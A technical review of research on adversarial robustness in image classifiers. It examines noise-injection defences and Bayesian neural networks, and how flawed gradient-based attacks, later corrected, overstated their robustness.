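Choosing a noise level for every layer by hand is impractical, so Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose it. Parametric noise injection (PNI) replaces each entry $v_i$ of a layer's weights with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_v^2),$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a trainable number, one per layer. PNI can treat inputs or activations the same way. Backpropagation holds the drawn noise fixed, so the gradient for $\alpha$ is $\sum_i \eta_i\,\partial L/\partial \tilde v_i$.

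Ordinary training removes the noise because noise makes the training images harder to fit. In a ResNet-20, a small residual network, every $\alpha$ fell from 0.25 to below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. To prevent this, Rakin and colleagues use adversarial training and exempt $\alpha$ from weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Training on perturbed images favors keeping some noise, provided that the noise is also on while PGD computes the perturbations. Even so, only the first five layers kept an $\alpha$ above 0.04, and in 12 of the 20 layers it fell below 0.01.

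PNI includes adversarial training, so it should be compared with the same network trained adversarially without noise. Rakin and colleagues also tested the trained networks with the noise switched off. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255, without averaging over draws.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
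| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

With the noise off, PNI was less robust than adversarial training alone on every network except ResNet-56. In most cases, then, training with noise had not produced a more robust function, and the gain depended on random noise at prediction time. The noise had probably weakened the PGD examples used in training, so the network learned less from them. It is unlikely that PNI did worse because the weights were tuned to the noise, since switching it off slightly raised ResNet-20's accuracy on unmodified images.

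Rakin and colleagues deny that random gradients are the main cause. They argue that more PGD steps would eventually break a defence that relied on random gradients, whereas their model's accuracy levelled off after 40 steps and was still above that of adversarial training at 100. But PGD with one noise draw per step can level off far from the best perturbation. They also tried ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences between the model's outputs. It succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images, compared with almost 80% against adversarial training alone. But the model draws new noise for each output, which also disturbs the differences ZOO uses, so this result is not an independent check.

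### PNI under averaged gradients

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) compared adversarially trained networks with and without PNI. They trained each version of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and each version of a DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on all 1,000. They attacked the networks using PGD with ten steps and five restarts. When they added EOT, they averaged 25 gradients per step for the ResNet-50 and five for the transformer. The table gives accuracies for a perturbation budget of 4/255.

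| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50, noise in weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| ResNet-50, noise in activations | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| DeiT-S, noise in weights | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Noise appeared to raise the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by almost ten points, but when the attack used averaging, accuracy was more than six points lower than without noise. All five versions of PNI that Popovic and colleagues tried on this network were less robust than the network without noise, at both 2/255 and 4/255. The remaining robustness came from adversarial training. The higher accuracy on unmodified images is also consistent with noise having weakened the attack used in training.

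They present PNI as a counterexample to the five warning signs of an uninformative gradient, which many designers treat as a checklist that clears a defence. This is slightly too strong, because they rely on Rakin and colleagues for the claim that PNI passes. One of the signs is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, but Rakin and colleagues did no sampling and argued only that PGD can break PNI at larger budgets. The counterexample does show that the checklist fails as designers apply it, though Athalye and colleagues never claimed that their list covered every case.

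### Noise before the last layer

Two later methods leave out adversarial training and reward the network directly for keeping its noise. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise to the features $f(x)$ that enter the last layer, so the logits are $W(f(x)+z)+b$ with $z\sim\mathcal N(0,C)$. The covariance matrix $C$ is trainable and allows the noise in different features to be correlated. Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) subtracts the following term from the training loss:

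$$\sum_{c} \ln\!\big(w_c^\top C\, w_c\big),$$

where $w_c$ is the weight vector of class $c$ and $w_c^\top C w_c$ is the variance of the noise that reaches its logit. The logarithm becomes very negative as the noise approaches zero, which stops the noise from vanishing. A penalty on large values in $W$ and $C$ keeps the term from growing without limit.

The idea comes from a theorem for two classes. If an attack can shift the noise-free score by at most $\Delta$, it can raise the probability of an error by at most $\Delta/\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top C w}$. With $\Delta=1$ and noise of standard deviation 4 in the score, the limit is ten percentage points. The theorem limits only the errors added by the attack. With the same noise and a noise-free score of 4, the classifier would be wrong 16% of the time even without an attack. For a deep network, $\Delta$ may also be so large that the limit exceeds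 100%. The designers checked the bound on a linear classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones.

*Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MFDV-SNN, which adds independent noise of strength $\sigma_i$ to each feature $i$. It rewards stronger noise by subtracting a multiple of $\sum_i\ln\sigma_i$ from the training loss. The noise has no fixed limit, but the gradient of the reward with respect to $\sigma_i$ shrinks as $1/\sigma_i$. Each prediction averages 15 draws. Both groups attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ten PGD steps.

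| Method | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT | Draws per step with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCA | 93.2% | 75.1% | 71.4% | 50 |
| MFDV-SNN | 93.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 80 |

These figures are hard to believe because they would mean that MFDV-SNN, a ResNet-18 trained only on unmodified images, beats the top RobustBench model, which reached 73.71% with adversarial training and a much larger network.

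There is also little reason to expect noise in this position to make gradient directions misleading. In WCA, the last layer is linear, so the noise adds $Wz$ to the logits and each logit's input gradient is the same on every draw. The noise affects only how cross-entropy weights the classes, and with two classes it can't change the gradient's direction. An attacker can therefore switch the noise off and apply a margin loss to $Wf(x)+b$, which gives the exact gradient of the average margin in one pass.

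A saturated softmax would better explain the failed attacks. If a network multiplies its features and its noise by ten, every noise draw gives the same label as before, but the reward for noise rises. The penalties on large parameters limit this scaling but don't rule it out. A margin of 12 would become 120, where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and averaging 80 such gradients still gives zero. This explanation is untested here, but the margin-loss attack would test it directly.

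One of WCA's ablations also suggests that the attack was weak. Eustratiadis and colleagues trained a network without noise, froze it, and then trained only the noise. Accuracy under PGD was 41.6%, compared with 3.9% for an undefended network, although the features and the average logits had not changed. The rest of WCA's apparent gain appeared only when the weights and the noise were trained together, and could come from a smoother function, larger logits or both. Averaging ten draws at prediction lowered accuracy under attack from 71.4% to 68.8%, so the randomness of a single draw explains little of the gain.

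### What the checklists rule out

Eustratiadis et al. and Yang et al. both go through the five warning signs to argue that their models' gradients are not obfuscated. Some of the checks are sound. FGSM damages both models less than PGD does, and PGD with an unlimited budget reduces accuracy to 0%.

The comparison with black-box attacks is much weaker. Both groups point out that PGD does more damage than changing one or two pixels, but a pixel attack may change those pixels by any amount, so the budgets are not comparable. Square Attack offers a fairer comparison, and the results for WCA look bad.

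| Budget | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 50.4% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| 16/255 | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| 64/255 | 28.2% | 36.9% |

Two of the five signs appear here: the black-box Square Attack beats the white-box attack by 22 points at 8/255, and increasing the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 hardly helps either attack. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because Square Attack queries the model many times and may have stopped on chance errors. Classifying the final images again with new noise draws would separate these errors from real adversarial examples. Square Attack also beats the white-box attack on MFDV-SNN at 32/255, where accuracy was 18.6% under Square Attack and 26.4% under 100-step PGD.

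The warning sign concerns images on which gradient attacks fail, so the random-sampling check should use those. Eustratiadis and colleagues instead took 100 images on which FGSM could fool the model and drew 1,000 random perturbations for each. The model still classified 98% correctly. Yang and colleagues did no sampling and gave the same answer as the PNI paper, that a larger budget breaks the model.

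MFDV-SNN also kept between 83.5% and 88.8% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Rakin and colleagues note that this attack should succeed on every image, since it has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Like FAB, it stops near the class boundary, where the next draw of noise can restore the correct label. The high accuracy therefore suggests that the attack failed and isn't evidence that the network is robust.

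Yang and colleagues treat their EOT result as confirmation that the gradients are not obfuscated. Averaging 80 draws lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is good evidence that variance between draws was not the main obstacle. It does not rule out obstacles that all draws share, such as a saturated softmax, a rugged loss or a poor choice of loss function. The number of steps is another weakness, because ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ cover a total distance of $\varepsilon$, only half the width of the allowed box.

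### Smoothing the loss

Averaging over draws improves the gradient at one point, but that gradient may not predict what happens a short distance away. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that many defences work by making the loss surface rugged, so that an attacker keeps climbing small bumps. Their targets include WCA, which several of them had designed. They replace the loss with its average over noisy copies of the input,

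$$\tilde L(x) = \mathbb E_{u}\big[L(x+u)\big], \qquad u\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2 I),$$

a form of the Weierstrass transform, which blurs a function with a Gaussian. In practice, the attacker adds noise to the current image $m$ times, computes gradients for $n$ draws of the model at each copy, and moves along the average of all $mn$ gradients. The noise serves only to compute the direction and does not become part of the adversarial example.

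In the earlier example of a loss with small ripples, the slope varied between −40 and 60 around a trend of 10. Blurring with a standard deviation of 0.002 would narrow that range to about 3 to 17, so the slope would always have the right sign. The noise must be large enough to remove the ripples, but not so large that it samples points where the loss behaves differently. Eustratiadis and colleagues settled on $s=0.05$ for normalized images and on $m=n=16$, which requires 256 gradients per step on a stochastic model.

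They attacked six defences at 8/255, all using a ResNet-18. They had retrained the four stochastic ones themselves. Learn2Perturb extends PNI with separately learned noise strengths, and SE-SNN rewards random noise in the next-to-last layer. The other two defences, Anti-Adversaries and k-winners-take-all, are deterministic. Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of the network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

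| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Smoothing made the attack stronger in every case, but for Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN most of the drop in accuracy came from taking 100 steps instead of ten. PNI also lost 18 points from the extra steps alone. WCA kept the highest accuracy, but its 37.6% was far below the 71.4% first reported. The retrained models may differ from the originals, so the attack may not account for all of that difference.

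The evidence for ruggedness is clearest for the two deterministic defences, which have no random draws to average. Smoothing still lowered their accuracy by 19 and 25 points in ten-step attacks. For stochastic defences, the effect of smoothing is harder to separate from that of extra sampling. Ten-step PGD left PNI with 50.6% accuracy. Averaging 16 draws reduced this to 49.1%, smoothing over 16 noisy copies to 48.7%, and doing both to 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two techniques solve different problems, but the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each technique alone used only 16. They tried up to 32 draws without smoothing, still far too few for a fair comparison. An attack with 256 draws and no smoothing would show how much of the extra drop under the combined attack comes from ruggedness.

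Smoothing does not find the worst case either. AutoAttack had already reduced a k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.50%, below the 30.7% left here after 100 smoothed steps.

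## Bayesian neural networks and the vanishing average gradient

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) also draws its weights at random, but from a distribution derived from the training data using Bayes' theorem, rather than from noise levels its designer sets for each layer. If the gradients of these draws cancelled out on average, averaging over more draws would not help an attacker, because the average would only get closer to zero. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this happens in a certain limit and makes BNNs "provably immune" to gradient-based attacks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, traced the apparent robustness in the supporting experiments to faulty attacks and found no meaningful robustness in their own BNNs.

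### The posterior and how to sample it

Training a BNN starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights that usually gives each one an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior,

$$p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

If two weight settings have the same prior density and the training labels are three times as likely under the first, the first has three times the posterior density of the second. To classify an image, the model draws several networks from the posterior and averages their predictions.

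Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from it by treating the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, and accepts or rejects the end point. Enough samples can make the result as accurate as needed, but Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

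Variational inference (VI) takes less computation. It uses a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances to match the posterior as closely as possible. The most common version is Bayes by Backprop. Monte Carlo dropout is another, and function-space variational inference (FSVI) is a newer one that works with the network's outputs instead of its weights. VI tends to underestimate the uncertainty, so its draws can be too similar.

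### The cancellation argument

The theorem by Carbone and colleagues concerns the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Handwritten digits form a thin, curved sheet in the 784-dimensional space of 28 × 28 greyscale images, most of which look like static. For a BNN with unlimited width, trained to convergence on unlimited data, the theorem states that at almost every point $x$ of the manifold

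$$\mathbb E_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big] = 0 .$$

The argument has four steps:

1. In this limit, every network in the posterior reaches zero loss on the whole manifold. The loss is constant along the manifold, so its gradient can only point at right angles to it.
2. For each network with orthogonal gradient $v$, there is another that gives the same outputs on the manifold and has orthogonal gradient $-v$. To construct it, one adds a function that is zero on the manifold and has the required slope away from it. A wide enough network can represent the sum.
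3. The two networks fit the data equally well, so a flat prior gives them the same posterior density.
4. Their gradients cancel, and so does the average over all such pairs.

The first step also applies to ordinary networks. If the data manifold contained every point within the perturbation budget of an image, a network with zero loss on the manifold would have no adversarial examples there. So in the limit, adversarial examples can exist only if there are directions around the image in which the data do not vary.

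A plane with all its data on the line $x_1=x_2$ shows the idea. Suppose the correct score at each point of the line is $x_1$, and a positive score means class 1. Every function

$$f_a(x) = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + a\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}$$

fits the data perfectly, whatever the value of $a$. At the point (1, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is $\big(\tfrac{1+a}{2},\tfrac{1-a}{2}\big)$. For $a=9$ that is (5, −4), so changing each input by 0.2 in the worst direction lowers the score by 1.8 and flips the label. For $a=-9$ the gradient is (−4, 5) and the opposite change flips it. The average of the two functions is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the worst change of 0.2 lowers its score only to 0.8. Both networks are fragile, but their average is not.

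The third step has a gap because a prior that is flat over weights need not be flat over functions. If the weight settings that produce $a=9$ fill twice the volume of those that produce $a=-9$, the average $a$ is 3 and the gradients don't cancel. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, therefore describes the 2020 cancellation result as a conjecture.

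Another difficulty is that a smooth, nonnegative loss has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, because it is at a minimum there. With squared error, for example, the gradient is $2(f-y)\nabla_x f$, which is zero for any network that fits the label $y$ exactly. In the strict limit, each network's loss gradient is already zero before averaging, so there is nothing to cancel. The cancellation argument makes more sense for the network's score, whose gradient can be large even where the fit is perfect. An attacker can use that gradient directly through a margin loss.

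### The proof through Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues prove the statement for the score. They use the fact that a very wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $K(x,x')$ specifies how closely the values at two inputs vary together. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with labels $y$ and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average function is

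$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad c = \big(K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}y .$$

Suppose that the data manifold is a linear subspace and $v$ is a direction orthogonal to it. If the kernel has the form $K(x,x')=g(x^\top x')$, the slope of $K(x,x_i)$ in direction $v$ is $g'(x^\top x_i)\,v^\top x_i$. Every training point $x_i$ lies in the subspace, so $v^\top x_i=0$ and every term is zero. The kernels of wide fully connected networks also depend on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$, but this dependence adds only a multiple of $v^\top x$, which is also zero when $x$ is in the subspace.

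The proof holds for any number of training points and extends to classification. It requires infinite width, Gaussian priors, a suitable kernel and, most importantly, data that lie in a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds if the kernel gives weight only to nearby training points. They also state the theorem for kernels based on $\sum_i (x_i-x_i')^l$ with any $l>1$, but the argument works in general only for $l=2$, the ordinary squared distance.

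If the data lie in a linear subspace, the cancellation occurs at any network width. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black, so a weight attached to one of them always multiplies zero during training. The data therefore do not affect that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior, with mean zero. This makes the average slope with respect to the pixel zero. Rotating the coordinates extends the result to every linear subspace, provided that all first-layer weights have the same Gaussian prior.

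This kind of robustness can be real, but it doesn't depend on random draws. With the common kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, moving a distance $t$ away from the subspace multiplies the average score by $\exp(-t^2/2\ell^2)$, so the score shrinks but keeps its sign. Kernel ridge regression, a deterministic method, computes exactly the same function $m(x)$. In an ordinary network, weight decay would similarly shrink the corner pixels' unused weights to zero.

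Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theory on a regression problem with data on the line $x_1=x_2$. The average gradient orthogonal to the line was 0.434 for an ordinary network with 16 hidden units and 0.123 for one with 512. For BNNs of the same widths, trained with HMC at the highest noise setting, it was 0.056 and 0.013. The BNNs' gradient along the line stayed near 1.2, as expected, because the correct output changes in that direction. The exact orthogonal average should be zero at every width, so the nonzero values for the BNNs probably came from imperfect sampling. The variance of the orthogonal gradient did not vanish, so individual networks drawn from the posterior remained vulnerable.

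### Why a zero gradient does not imply robustness

The theorem concerns the slope on the manifold, but an adversarial example lies some distance off it. Let $t$ be the distance moved off the manifold, and suppose the posterior contains two equally likely networks with scores $1+5t-20t^2$ and $1-5t-20t^2$. Their slopes at $t=0$ are 5 and −5, so the average slope is zero. But the average score is $1-20t^2$, which is −0.8 at $t=0.3$, so the label is wrong there. The average slope at $t=0.01$ is −0.4, so PGD with a random start at that point would move outwards. Even a one-step attack would succeed with any nonzero gradient sign, because the average score falls on both sides of $t=0$.

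Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM could still succeed when the average gradient is tiny, because it ignores the gradient's size. They also concede that no real network reaches the limit and that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a given network comes.

Evidence from an ordinary-sized BNN weighs against the theory. In Däubener and Fischer's FashionMNIST network, the variance of the gradient was only about three times the squared length of its average. If the gradients cancelled completely, that ratio would be infinite.

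### The 2020 experiment

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and FashionMNIST and attacked 500 images from each with a budget of 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They averaged the loss gradient over 250 posterior samples and ran FGSM and 15-step PGD. For comparison, they also ran a random attack that shifted each pixel up or down by 0.1. The table gives the share of images the networks still classified correctly.

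| Data and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues take this to confirm that the average gradient vanishes. It is also a standard warning sign that an attack has failed. The random-sign results set an upper bound on the networks' robustness. For the HMC network, at most 85.0% of the MNIST images were safe, 11 points below the FGSM estimate.

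The theory does not predict this pattern either. If the true average were zero, the estimate from 250 samples would be leftover noise, and FGSM would do about as much harm as random signs. An attack can do much less harm than random signs if it hardly changes the image, which happens when the computed gradient is exactly zero. The figures fit that explanation. FGSM left the MNIST network with 96.0% accuracy, and Feng and colleagues measured 95.89% without any attack when they reran the experiment. PGD left the FashionMNIST network trained with VI at 91.6%, close to the 92% that Carbone and colleagues report for such a network on unmodified images.

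They also plotted 784,000 gradient entries from 1,000 images per dataset, and these shrank towards zero as the number of posterior samples rose to 100. Averages of noisy numbers shrink like this whether or not their true mean is zero. If an entry's true mean is a twentieth of its standard deviation, the average of 100 samples is about ten times smaller than a single sample, but it has the correct sign 69% of the time.

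A larger experiment covered more than 1,000 BNN architectures and hyperparameter settings. Among networks trained with HMC, the more accurate ones were also more robust to FGSM, the opposite of the trend for ordinary networks. With VI, the link between accuracy and robustness was weaker or reversed. Saturation could produce the correlation seen with HMC, since more accurate networks are often more confident and confident networks have smaller loss gradients. Carbone and colleagues also used a different attack strength for each method, which makes the comparison between HMC and VI uneven.

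### New attacks in 2022

Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the table with one that includes ordinary networks of the same architecture, which has one hidden layer of 512 units. The budget was again 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST, and they averaged each gradient over 50 posterior samples. CW stands for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
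| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

These results look more plausible. PGD is now stronger than FGSM in every row, and the MNIST network trained with VI keeps 50.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.8% in the earlier paper. Part of that drop may come from the different architecture. The HMC networks still lose very little accuracy on MNIST, but they are seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network before any attack.

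To rule out failing gradients as the explanation, Bortolussi and colleagues ran ZOO, the black-box attack that Rakin and colleagues used on PNI. ZOO was also much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and least effective on BNNs trained with HMC. This is weaker support than it seems, because ZOO relies on small differences in the loss, which can round to zero when the softmax saturates. The test also used the same unequal attack strengths as the earlier experiment. Square Attack would have been a more independent check.

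### Errors in the published attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind four papers that claimed robustness for BNNs. In the code for the 2020 and 2022 papers they found three problems:

- The attack averages the gradients of the individual losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the average prediction, which usually gives a stronger attack.
- The networks produce very large logits, so the gradient is exactly zero for a large fraction of the samples.
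- The code applies the softmax function twice. BNN software usually returns probabilities, while standard attack software expects logits and converts them again.

Averaging the gradients was more a choice than a mistake, because the theorem is about the average gradient. With ten classes, the second softmax limits the loss to between 1.46, when the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and 2.46, when it gives a wrong class a probability of 1. Without it, the loss would range from 0 to infinity. On an image that the network classifies with near certainty, however, the second softmax changes the length of the gradient but hardly its direction, so a step that uses only the gradient's sign should be almost unaffected. The zero gradients were probably the most damaging problem.

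This fix to the attack resembles the one that broke defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the perturbation, removed the extra softmax, attacked the average prediction, and then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy fell to 11.62% under FGSM and 2.19% under 40-step PGD. The VI network's accuracy fell to 51.45% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

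These numbers are not directly comparable with the originals, because Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% reflects the larger budget and additional steps as well as the better attack. Running the corrected attack on the same networks at 0.1 would have isolated the effect of the errors. The corrected attack does show that the networks have no robustness at 0.3, where Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network keeps 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

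Another paper in the review, by Jiaru Zhang and others (2021), adds a penalty to BNN training to make the network more robust. Its attack computed each gradient from a single randomly drawn network and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, so every step jumped to a corner of the allowed box. At a budget of 0.16, accuracy under PGD was 11.38% with the original code and 4.22% with the corrected code. The original attack already caused the network to misclassify most images despite the second softmax, which also suggests that the extra softmax does limited harm by itself.

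Feng and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct in the infinite limit, but they see no support in it for the robustness reported on real networks.

### Results by inference method

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with four inference methods. Each attack step used the loss of the prediction averaged over ten posterior samples, and each final prediction averaged 100 samples. The attack budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the networks classified at least 92% of unmodified images correctly.

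| Inference method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44 | 0.57 | 32.79 | 6.73 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19 | 0.52 | 18.45 | 5.37 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.60 | 0.64 | 13.95 | 5.50 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| FSVI | 41.94 | 0.60 | 23.93 | 5.45 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| None (ordinary network) | 37.18 | 1.10 | 34.73 | 8.02 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

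Under PGD, no BNN was clearly more robust than the ordinary network, and on MNIST and FashionMNIST all of them were slightly less robust. Testing with FGSM alone would have been misleading. On CIFAR-10, FSVI looked almost twice as robust as an ordinary network under FGSM, but that advantage disappeared under 40-step PGD.

The budgets are large enough to break almost any network without adversarial training, so these results can't rule out a modest advantage for BNNs at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller budgets and found no marked advantage, though robust accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and the training settings.

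The HMC result is the most relevant to the theorem and also the least certain. The chain described in the paper used 10,000 training images and kept 100 samples after a warm-up of 100, with 20 simulation steps of size 0.001 between samples. A chain this short may stay close to a single solution, in which case its samples would hardly differ in the directions where their gradients should cancel. The paper reports about 96% accuracy for this setup but 99.26% in its table of MNIST results, so the table may describe a different chain. Carbone and colleagues also used short simulated paths. Both groups' results are therefore relevant to the BNNs that people can train at present, but they do not establish how an exact posterior would behave.

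### Detecting adversarial examples by their uncertainty

A BNN that mislabels an adversarial example might still be useful if it were visibly unsure. The networks in the posterior agree where there are training data and can disagree elsewhere, so an image pushed off the data manifold should produce conflicting predictions. The usual measure splits the entropy $\mathcal H$ of the average prediction into two parts:

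$$\underbrace{\mathcal H\big(\mathbb E_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb E_w\big[\mathcal H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathcal I(y;w)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} .$$

Suppose there are two classes and two draws. If both draws give each class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it data uncertainty. If one draw gives the first class 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total is still 0.69, but 0.37 of it comes from the difference between the draws. A detector rejects inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

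In 2017, Reuben Feinman and others made an early proposal of this kind based on dropout, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. In 2018, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal reported that model uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout helped to detect adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several errors in Smith and Gal's code. The network's normalization layers were in training mode, so their output depended on the other images in the batch, and the evaluation processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches. Another error clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This removed most of their content, so the network processed them all alike and gave them low uncertainty. The attack also applied softmax twice. After the corrections, the detector did no better than chance.

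For their own networks, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first 12.5%. They also designed PGD+ for this purpose, an attack that uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty.

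| Data and inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 |
| MNIST, FSVI | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

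Ordinary PGD defeated most of the detectors, although it does not take uncertainty into account. It keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, which makes the networks confident in the wrong class. Detection seems to work under FGSM, partly because many attacked images still get the right label. These correctly labelled images also explain how one score could exceed the supposed maximum of 87.5%.

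HMC on MNIST still scores 60.16% under PGD+, which is above chance, so Feng and colleagues go too far in concluding that all methods fail and come close to the minimum. More accurate inference may make uncertainty somewhat harder to fake, although an attack that uses more than ten posterior samples per step might remove this advantage.

They also attacked a more common use of BNNs, detecting images of a kind absent from the training data. The attacker slightly changes a picture of clothing so that a digit classifier becomes confident about it, and the detector then rejects genuine digits before the altered clothing. On the same scale, the HMC network's score fell from 83.92% to 47.16%, and FSVI's from 84.10% to 15.45%. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the scores of all three methods fell to about 15%.

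### Work since 2024

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that attackers could break BNNs by averaging gradients over posterior samples. They considered the computation this takes a bigger problem for defenders, who have to test several models or train on adversarial examples, than for an attacker, who needs only one such example. Recent papers still disagree about whether to assume that Bayesian models are robust. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, cite Feng and colleagues as showing that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, but describe the weaknesses of such models as "still under foundational debates".

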